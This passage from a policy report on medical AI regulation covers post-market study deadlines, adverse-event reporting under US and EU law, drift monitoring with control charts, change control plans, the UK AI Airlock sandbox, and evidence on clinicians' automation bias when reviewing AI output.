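Even a clear negative result may not end sales quickly. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. In 2019, the company reported that a trial of about 1,700 women had found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it, and the agency did not reach a final decision until April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe the drug during those four years.

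In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. It also required companies to report progress about every six months and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA first used that procedure for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. The case was easy because the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States. Too little time has passed to tell whether the new powers make trials finish sooner.

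### Study orders for medical devices

The FDA can require studies of a device after sale as a condition of premarket approval. It can also order them for other devices, including those that reach the market through 510(k), under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if, among other grounds, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin the study. The FDA can generally require no more than three years of data unless the manufacturer agrees to more.

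These powers have a mixed record. When the FDA approved silicone breast implants from two companies in 2006, it required each to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. Five years later, the agency reported that one company had three-year data on only about 21% of its participants. The study had not reached its end date and the implants stayed on the market, but with data missing for about four in five women, researchers could learn little about rare complications.

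In 2012 the FDA ordered 34 manufacturers to study surgical mesh, a net-like implant that surgeons placed through the vagina to support pelvic organs. Most stopped selling those products instead of running the studies. By 2019 only two manufacturers still sold mesh for the remaining type of prolapse repair, and the FDA ordered them to stop because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. The orders took a poorly tested product off the market, but this took seven years, and surgeons could not easily remove the mesh from women who already had it.

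Section 522 orders could apply to most AI devices, but the timetable suits implants better than software. A developer that updates its product every year could replace the version that worried the FDA before the deadline for starting the study.

### When the model changes before the study ends

An AI study may describe a product that nobody uses any more, whereas a five-year drug trial still describes the drug on sale at the end because the molecule has not changed. Suppose a three-year AI study enrols patients at a steady rate and the developer releases a new version every nine months. Only the last quarter of the patients will be treated with the final version. If the analysis takes another nine months, hospitals will by then be using a version that no patient in the study encountered.

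NICE asks the maker of DERM to report which version it tested and how it will monitor the effect of updates. The company must also tell NICE about any significant change that affects the study. After such a change, somebody still has to judge how much of the earlier evidence applies to the new version.

One solution is to freeze the version in the hospitals taking part. This makes the results easier to interpret, but patients there may get worse software than patients elsewhere, and urgent security fixes would still have to be installed. A company that rents its model may be unable to freeze it. OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o is far shorter than any period NICE or BfArM allows for producing evidence.

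AI also has an advantage over drugs here, because developers can test new versions on past patients' data. If a hospital has kept the images from a study, the developer can run each new version on them and compare its answers with the known diagnoses. This can show whether an update has made the software less accurate, provided the developer hasn't also used those images for training. It cannot show whether dermatologists will trust the new version more or order fewer biopsies. To study those questions, researchers can treat the product and its updates as one service and measure whether patients do better in hospitals that subscribe to it. The result then reflects both the software and how well the company maintains it, but it becomes a poor guide if the company later replaces the model with a very different one.

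Withdrawing software should also be easier in principle, because a company can switch it off everywhere in a day and few patients depend on a scan-reading tool as they might on a drug. But Lovell and colleagues point out that a hospital that stops using a product loses the money spent on training staff and connecting it to other systems, and that removing it may cost more still.

### Why deadlines slip

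A developer whose product is already on sale has little to gain from finishing a study that might end those sales. The German prices allow a rough estimate of the incentive. Let *P* be the price during the trial, *N* the negotiated price after a successful one, and *q* the chance that the study fails. If the trial runs late, the developer receives *P* for each extra prescription. If it had finished on time, the developer would have received *N* after a success and nothing after a failure. Without refunds, the gain from delay is therefore

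*P* − (1 − *q*)*N*

This comes to about €398 per prescription, given the average prices of €552 and €227 and the 32% failure rate among completed German trials. The table shows how different payment rules would change that figure.

| Payment rule after the first year | Developer's gain from delay, per prescription |
|---|---|
| Developer's own price, no refund | €398 |
| Price cut to the negotiated level, no refund | €73 |
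| Developer's own price, full refund | €0 |
| Developer's own price, but failed developers repay only half of what they owe | €88 |
| Price cut to the negotiated level, and failed developers repay half | €36 |

The estimate leaves out the cost of running the app and the extra sales that permanent listing may bring, both of which make delay less attractive. It also leaves out honest reasons for delay, such as slow recruitment, which early access to the product can cause.

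Once a product is in use, removing it also draws objections from patients who believe it helps them and hospitals that have reorganised their work around it. Those who would be better off without it usually don't know that they would be. The developer has the most to lose and can go to court, as the makers of sinCephalea did.

### What could make deadlines hold

In theory, Germany's refund rule removes the developer's gain from delay, but nine developers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025, and GKV-Spitzenverband puts the refunds at risk from removed apps at more than €25 million. The developers most likely to owe a full refund are those whose only product has just failed. Cutting the price while the study continues protects insurers better in these cases, because they never pay the money they would otherwise have to reclaim. Several German developers voluntarily cut their prices this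 way in 2025. Requiring developers to keep part of their income in a protected account until the study ended would reduce the remaining risk.

Germany caps the price of many apps and sets lower caps for those on trial, but it exempts apps whose main function relies on AI. These apps are the most likely to change before their studies end, yet they are not subject to one of the rules meant to limit what insurers pay for unproven benefits.

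Price cuts also have limits. They put little pressure on a developer that gives a hospital tool away to gain customers or data, and a small company may need the income to pay for its trial. Germany has also provided for prices that, from 2026, depend partly on results, with developers collecting data on use, satisfaction and patients' own reports of their health. GKV-Spitzenverband, the health insurers' association, expects this to yield no useful knowledge, and industry groups make the same complaint in vfa's *Neue DiGA-Verordnung sorgt für mehr Bürokratie statt für bessere Versorgung* (2026). The objection has some force, since a patient who reports feeling better might have improved without the app.

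With automatic expiry, the regulator no longer has to build a case for withdrawal. Instead, the developer has to request more time and justify it. But expiry also removes useful products whose studies are merely late. If overdue German apps succeeded as often as the others, two in three of those removed at the deadline would later have shown a benefit. The true share is probably lower, because developers that expect bad results have more reason to delay. A less drastic default would close the product to new patients or hospitals at the deadline but let existing users continue for a fixed period. This would stop the developer's growth immediately without abruptly ending anyone's treatment.

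Fines work only if they exceed what the developer earns by delaying, and an insolvent company cannot pay them, so they suit large manufacturers better. The 2022 American law also made it an offence for a drug company to neglect its confirmatory trial, so the FDA can threaten a penalty without removing a drug that patients are using.

Starting the study before approval has the best evidence behind it. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that withdrawing cancer drug approvals took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. Companies that start early may be better organised in other ways, so the requirement alone might not save as much time. But an early start also solves the recruitment problem, because patients join before they can get the drug outside the trial.

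NICE asks for less. Six months after publishing a plan, it checks that the developer has agreements to collect the data, but hospitals may already be using the tool by then. Starting use before data collection is especially risky for AI, because both study designs NICE suggests for DERM need hospitals that have not yet installed it. A hospital can count its biopsies from old records, but it cannot measure afterwards how long dermatologists spent on each case before the software arrived. If every hospital installs the tool in the first year, there will also be no hospitals without it to use for comparison.

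## How are AI systems monitored and updated after approval?

Regulators learn about failures in approved AI products mainly from reports by developers and hospitals. Reporting works well when a device visibly breaks, but a wrong answer from an AI tool usually looks like a right one. Developers and hospitals therefore also have to track performance over many cases. When they find a fault, the developer has to change the approved product, and the change needs checking too.

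### From a hospital ward to a recall

Suppose an American hospital uses FDA-cleared software that looks for bleeding on brain scans and moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. After routine maintenance, the hospital's scanner starts producing images with slightly different contrast, and the software misses a large bleed. No radiologist reads the scan for four hours, and the patient survives with permanent brain damage.

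The radiologist who eventually reads the scan is the first person likely to notice. She can see the bleed and the missing flag, but she knows that the software misses some bleeds, so she may treat this as an ordinary miss and report nothing. If she tells the hospital's safety team, the hospital has 10 working days under federal rules to report the injury to the developer. If the patient had died, the hospital would also have had to tell the FDA. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices have no reporting duty.

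The developer has 30 days from learning of the event to report it to the FDA. It must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again. The deadline is five working days if the developer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Even if everyone meets the ordinary deadlines, the FDA may not hear of the injury until about six weeks after the hospital recognised it, and other hospitals with the same scanner could miss bleeds in the meantime.

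Once the developer traces the problem to the contrast setting, it might send out a patch or tell hospitals not to use the software with that scanner. If the correction is meant to reduce a health risk, the developer must report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA can treat the correction as a recall even though no product leaves the hospital. Most recalls are voluntary, but if the agency finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, it can order the developer to stop distributing the product and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The agency can then order a recall after offering a hearing.

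Manufacturers often miss the deadlines. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4.4 million reports on devices of all kinds. About 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, and 9% took more than six months.

### Reporting in the European Union

The developer would have less time to report if the hospital were in Germany. EU device law generally allows 15 days for a serious incident, but only 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, which would probably include this patient's brain damage. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets similar limits, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes it as a duty to notify national market surveillance authorities promptly.

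| Law | Who reports | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Hospital | Death (to the FDA and the developer) or serious injury (to the developer) | 10 working days |
| US device law | Developer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days |
| US device law | Developer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health | 5 working days |
| EU device law | Developer | Serious incident | 15 days |
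| EU device law | Developer | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days |
| EU device law | Developer | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Serious incident | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The missed bleed would therefore be reported only under device law, while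 a tool that unlawfully discriminated against a group of patients might need a report under the AI Act.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, under a written plan. Makers of medical devices can build this into the monitoring already required by device law. But the EU has delayed the Act's high-risk rules. For AI covered by product-safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. Until then, medical AI in practice remains under device law. The European Commission may also limit AI Act duties where a product law gives equal protection, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Some device makers had hoped for more relief, but Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that they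 will still have to comply with both laws.

Device law also suits gradual failures better than the AI Act does. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the AI Act has no reporting duty for incidents that are less than serious. Device law counts any deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and developers must report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. They can only report such a rise if someone has kept count of the minor incidents.

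### What the FDA's database captures

US reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports across 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Most of the devices had none. They may rarely fail, or hospitals may rarely recognise and report the failures, and nobody can tell which from the database. It also doesn't record how often hospitals use a product, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate.

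Even when an event is reported, the AI's part in it can be unclear. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. About 25% described a problem that might have involved the AI, and 35% contained too little information to tell. The people who file reports often don't know which software version was running or what data it received, and without those facts the developer may not be able to reproduce the error.

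*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 reports. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, were the main contributor in 82% of cases. Mistakes in how people used the device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. These shares describe what people report, which may differ from what goes wrong. A technician sees at once that an image has failed to load, but a missed bleed is found only if someone checks the software's answer against the patient's actual condition. Babic and colleagues argue that a system built around individual events is badly suited to detecting drift, which shows up only across many patients. Ren and colleagues' study of recalls used the same database, so these gaps affect its findings too.

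### Tracking inputs, outputs and outcomes

The hospital in the example could have found the scanner problem before anyone was hurt. The earliest sign would have been a change in the inputs, which software can detect by comparing the contrast of each day's images with that of the images used in testing. Such a change is only a warning, because the tool may still work well. The next sign would have been a change in the outputs. If the tool usually flags 8% of scans and the share drops to 5%, either it is missing bleeds or fewer patients have them.

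Outcomes show whether an AI system's answers were correct, but they arrive later. For brain scans the wait is short, because the hospital can compare each of the system's flags with the radiologist's final report. For Eye2Gene, a research tool that helps identify inherited eye disease, the genetic tests that could confirm an answer may take a long time and are often inconclusive.

Developers can also rerun a benchmark of old cases at regular intervals, not only when they release an update. Because the cases never change, the benchmark cannot detect changes in a hospital's patients or scanners, and it becomes less representative as they change. If developers replace the old cases with newer ones, they can no longer compare the results directly with earlier ones.

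Small groups of patients need separate checks. If a skin-cancer tool's detection rate fell from 90% to 70% among patients with dark skin, who account for 5% of the cancers, the overall rate would drop by only one percentage point. A hospital that sees 40 cancers a year would see about two in these patients, so it could not detect the fall on its own.

Written answers are harder to score. Clinicians can check a random sample for invented facts or missing allergies. A second language model can check far more, but it may miss some of the same errors as the first. The British health service's Safe Summarisation project, which uses a language model to summarise patient records, found that relying only on a second model to check the summaries was not enough, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

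### Choosing an alarm threshold

A *control chart* plots a measure over time and triggers an alarm when the measure crosses a limit that normal variation would seldom reach. Suppose a tool summarizes 2,000 patient records a week and normally omits something important from 4% of them. Clinicians check a random 100 summaries each week. On average they find four faulty ones, with a standard deviation of about two (the square root of 100 × 0.04 × 0.96). The usual rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, so 10 faulty summaries in a week's sample would trigger an alarm.

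The table shows the effect of different alarm thresholds if an update doubles the rate of faulty summaries to 8%. The last column gives the number of extra faulty summaries the tool produces before the alarm goes off, at 80 a week.

| Faulty summaries needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the doubled rate | Extra faulty summaries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
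| 8 | 21 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 145 |
| 9 | 53 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 196 |
| 10 | 146 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 288 |
| 12 | 29 years | 9.7 weeks | 778 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 almost eliminates false alarms but lets through five times as many extra faulty summaries. The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If the response is an afternoon of extra checking, a false alarm every 21 weeks is a small burden. But if staff have to switch off a tool that several wards rely on, they may start to ignore alarms that keep proving false.

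A chart that remembers earlier weeks can do better with small, lasting changes. One common type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up the excess over a reference value, here 6:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 6)

where *x*ₜ is the number of faulty summaries in week *t*. Counts of 7, 8, 7 and 9 would never trigger an alarm set at 10, but the running total would rise from 1 to 3, 4 and 7. With a limit of 6, the hospital would investigate in the fourth week.

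These calculations don't determine which changes matter. A large hospital group may detect a statistically clear rise in trivial spelling errors, but a single fatal omission at a small clinic may not show up as a trend. The MHRA's sandbox repeatedly found that developers need thresholds based on clinical importance as well as statistics. Octopath, a pathology tool in the sandbox, caught about 91% of cases overall, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. A limit that ignored such shifts would raise alarms when the software was working normally.

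### When a correct warning looks wrong

Outcome data can mislead when a tool predicts something that doctors can prevent. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward and 100 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. If nobody acted on the flags, the records would show that 40% of them were correct and that the tool caught 80% of the patients who deteriorated. The table shows the same tool's apparent performance when doctors respond.

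| Share of flagged cases that treatment prevents | Patients who deteriorate, flagged / not flagged | Alarms that appear correct | Deteriorations that appear caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 40 / 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Three-quarters | 20 / 20 | 10% | 50% |

The tool's measured performance falls as it helps to save more patients. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a useful tool. A developer that retrained the model on the same records could do more damage, because the model would learn that patients with the warning signs usually recover. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with intensive-care records in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. After a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients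 it correctly leaves unflagged.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each alarm, but outcomes are still hard to compare because sicker patients usually get more treatment. Withholding alarms for a random group of patients allows a fairer comparison, though an ethics committee may reasonably refuse this once doctors believe the alarms save lives. Approval is easier to get before the tool goes live, when the hospital can run the software without showing staff the alarms and record what happens to patients.

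### Changes approved in advance

Under the ordinary US rules, the developer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that needs frequent fixes, this can leave hospitals with a known fault while the developer waits for clearance. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a regulator approve certain changes before the developer makes them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalised guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

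Under the guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes each planned change and specifies whether the developer will make it everywhere or only at certain sites. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against fixed criteria and releasing it to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might interact. If an update fails its tests, the developer cannot release it under the plan.

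An example the FDA first published in 2019 describes software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the developer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches at least as many real emergencies. The developer then discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The developer would need to submit a new application to sell it for that purpose, however well the prediction worked, because the plan does not cover the new claim.

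The 2022 law also limits the comparisons with earlier devices through which most AI devices reach the market. A competitor may compare its product only with the version that the FDA originally cleared, so changes that the agency never examined individually cannot become the standard for the next product.

Britain has supported the idea without giving it a legal basis. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 (Hill, 2026, *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices*). They would let developers of medical software set out future changes in a plan (Latham & Watkins, *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*). The provisions would apply only to products that an outside body assesses, which excludes class I software.

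### When another company changes the model

A change plan assumes that the developer decides what changes and when. A product built on another company's language model may also change because that company updates or retires the model. In February 2026 the MHRA brought together developers, clinicians and regulators to discuss such cases. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, most participants thought that small changes to a product's standing instructions could fit within a plan, but that switching to a different version of the underlying model usually could not.

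Safe Summarisation's own plan is more permissive. It covers changes to the underlying model and classes them as major or minor, depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in a similar way. The difference matters when a developer has three months' notice that its model will shut down, as users of GPT-4o had. If the plan doesn't cover the switch, the developer may have to get a new approval in that time or withdraw the product.

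Two models with the same family name can behave quite differently. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 stored cases on the old model and the new one, and each gets 40 wrong. If only 10 of those errors are the same, the new model has corrected 30 old errors and made 30 new ones. If most of the new errors concern children, the product has become more dangerous for them even though its overall error rate hasn't changed. A sensible plan would therefore require the developer to compare the models case by case and have clinicians review every answer that got worse.

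Participants in the workshop also wanted plans to specify when a product returns to an earlier version. A developer cannot do this if the earlier version relies on a model that its owner has shut down. To prepare for that, the developer could keep a second approved model in reserve, or pay for dedicated access to the old one for as long as the owner permits. Participants thought that returning to working without AI might be unrealistic.

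Companies in the MHRA's sandbox reported that models from other firms can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. A nightly benchmark can show when the answers shifted but not why, and the developer may depend on the model's owner to find the cause.

### What the UK's AI Airlock found

The MHRA's regulatory sandbox, AI Airlock, chose seven products from 51 applications for its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. It used three of them, Safe Summarisation, Eye2Gene and the skin-cancer tool DeepX AI, to examine monitoring and change plans.

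Safe Summarisation produced the clearest practical result by joining its monitoring to its change plan. The measures it tracks in daily use, such as the rate of invented facts and the completeness of summaries, also determine whether an update can go ahead. If the new version misses a threshold, the system blocks the change. This prevents a developer from judging an update on a convenient test while ignoring users' experience since the last update.

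The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. The developer of DeepX AI asked whether a plan could let clinicians confirm fewer of the tool's answers over time, which would leave the model unchanged but could let more errors reach patients. The developer also wanted a plan that would let it retrain the model if monitoring revealed poor results on darker skin. Britain has too few suitable images for this, and the workshop did not settle whether a regulator should accept foreign or artificial ones instead. Retraining can also improve results for one group while making them worse for another, so the developer would have to recheck every group after each change.

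Workshop participants agreed that the effects of small updates can add up. If each update may lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point, ten updates could lower it by five points. An update plan can prevent this by requiring that every new version be compared with the one the regulator first approved, as well as with the previous one. Participants did not agree on how much accumulated change should trigger a fresh assessment.

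The sandbox also compared laboratory tests with more realistic ones. TORTUS, a tool that turns consultations into clinical notes, had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it. The safeguard worked in the laboratory but made no significant difference in the realistic tests, because ordinary users were not trying to manipulate the tool. A filter for invented content worked in both settings. In the realistic tests, about 39% of notes contained material outside the tool's intended purpose without safeguards, and 20% did with them. These tests, which the MHRA calls "real-world testing", used past or artificial data away from patient care, so they do not show how often such notes would have affected treatment.

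The programme included seven products, only three of them in this part, so the findings are better evidence of where plans run into problems than of whether the plans make patients safer. An independent evaluation found that participants valued the discussions but wanted them to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought tests should last six to 12 months, longer than the programme had allowed.

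The third phase focuses on monitoring products in use and managing them throughout their working lives. Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA planned to choose the first group of developers in November. The second-phase recommendations give the new phase specific work to do, including setting clearer rules on which monitoring results should allow, pause or end a planned change.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay

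Developers and hospitals each hold part of the information needed to monitor an AI system. The developer knows which version is running and can compare many sites, while the hospital knows what happened to its patients and whether someone has adjusted the scanner. The AI Act accordingly requires developers to analyse performance data, and deployers such as hospitals to watch the system in use and report serious incidents. But Article 72 says only that deployers may supply the data, so a developer can be required to monitor a system without having a right to the records it needs.

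In Britain, NHS safety standards place strong duties on hospitals, while device law focuses on manufacturers. Participants in the MHRA's workshop said this leaves it unclear who must keep a service running safely when a product fails.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in December 2025 that developers should bear more responsibility for monitoring after sale, because small and rural hospitals often lack the staff and expertise to do it. That would save its members money, but independent evidence supports the point about capacity. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those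 in larger systems were more likely to have made these checks. Later government figures suggest that checking has become more common. Both sources rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could truthfully say it had evaluated a model if it had checked it only once, before installing it.

A small hospital that can afford fewer checks will also take longer to notice a rise in errors. Checking 100 summaries a week at three minutes each takes five hours, whatever the size of the hospital. If a small hospital checked only 25 a week and set an alarm at four faulty summaries, it would get a false alarm about every 60 weeks and take 7.4 weeks on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. A larger hospital checking 100, with a similar rate of false alarms, would notice in 2.5 weeks on average.

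Eight small hospitals could pool their results and check a combined 200 summaries a week. With an alarm threshold of 15, they would have a false alarm about every 66 weeks and take about 11 days to detect a fault that affected all of them. Pooling would help catch a bad software update, which reaches every customer at once. But if a fault affected only one hospital, the pooled chart would take around six months to raise an alarm, much longer than that hospital's own chart. A shared service would therefore also have to keep a separate chart for each hospital.

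Some shared monitoring services already exist. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports across many sites. In England, Safe Summarisation explored whether the NHS's national data platform could support monitoring. Such services spread the cost of software and analysts, but each hospital still has to supply usable data and have someone to act on alarms.

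If developers pay for monitoring, they can spread the cost across all their customers through the price. But this also gives the company that would lose sales control over the evidence of failure. A regulator could charge developers a fee and have an independent registry do the analysis, although a flat fee would burden small companies most. Who pays becomes a more urgent question if the FDA accepts less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring, because hospitals that cannot monitor products would then be using ones that had also been tested less.

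## Can human supervision make up for missing evidence?

Regulators often allow the use of an unverified system if a person supervises it. A doctor who checks every answer can stop harmful ones even if nobody knows how often the system produces them. Supervision also keeps a person responsible for the decision, which patients say they want. From August 2028, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk medical AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. In the United States, some decision-support software falls outside device regulation partly because professionals can check the basis of its recommendations.

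The strictest form of supervision requires a person to approve each output before it reaches the patient, as with the first 100 acne prescriptions in Utah's pilot. Another form lets the system act by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as operators in control rooms do. This protects people only if harm develops slowly enough for the supervisor to notice and act. A hospital can also review a sample of outputs afterwards, which is too late for the patients in the sample but can expose a fault before it affects many more.

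### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to be able to judge the case without the system's help. A radiologist can read the scan herself, but a doctor who consults a tool about a rare disease often does so because he knows little about the disease.

The reviewer also needs the relevant information and the time to use it. A summary that leaves out a severe allergy looks complete, and the doctor can find the omission only by reading the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes.

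Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### How many errors review removes

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of outputs are still wrong. If they come to trust the system and catch only 30%, 1.4% are wrong. Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. With an error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a share *f* of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, the share of wrong outputs after review is

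*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

| Reviewers' performance | Wrong outputs left per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| Catch 80% of errors | 40 |
| Catch 30% of errors | 140 |
| Catch 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, when three-quarters are hard | 130 |
| Catch 80% of errors but spoil 1% of correct outputs | 138 |

A reviewer who does well on ordinary cases may do badly on the ones the system gets wrong. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 bleeds on brain scans, and a radiologist working alone also misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss about one. If both miss the same 10 faint bleeds, the radiologist's review catches none of the software's mistakes.

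Spoiling correct outputs during review matters because a system that errs in 2% of cases produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, review does more harm than good once they spoil more than about 1.6% of the correct outputs, assuming all mistakes are equally serious.

### What clinicians do when the system is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or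 erosion?*, a review that describes the experiment, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Its error rate over the last 40 mammograms was also higher than most hospitals would accept.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure how they would have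 done without it.

Pathologists in a randomised crossover trial did better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI model they used was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The other 108 may include errors the pathologists missed, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without AI too.

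In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement on tissue images was above or below a 25% threshold. AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments and to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### When doctors and AI miss the same cases

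Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

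The published counts also show that the physicians caught 34% of CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those. One reason is that the questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians. Before seeing its answer, they were wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 27% of the cases it got right. The physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which CORA was right. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians' final answers.

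CORA's citations helped the physicians accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more convincing. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the most plausible wrong answers may simply have seemed better supported. Even so, the result raises doubts about rules that rely on professionals being able to check the basis of a recommendation.

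### Trials in which AI helped

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. Seventy US clinicians working through written cases scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. For those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

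The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several trials, in which clinicians often do better with AI than without it, but adding a clinician does not automatically improve on the AI alone. These trials are good evidence for giving doctors AI, but weaker evidence for relying on doctors to make an unverified system safe, because that depends on whether a reviewer reduces the AI's harmful mistakes.

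Written cases probably understate what a doctor adds, because on a ward the doctor can examine the patient and may notice that the record is wrong. Review also works well when the doctor already knows the facts. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in.

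Doctors in ordinary practice do not seem to copy AI wholesale either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not detect a doctor occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion.

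### How scrutiny fades

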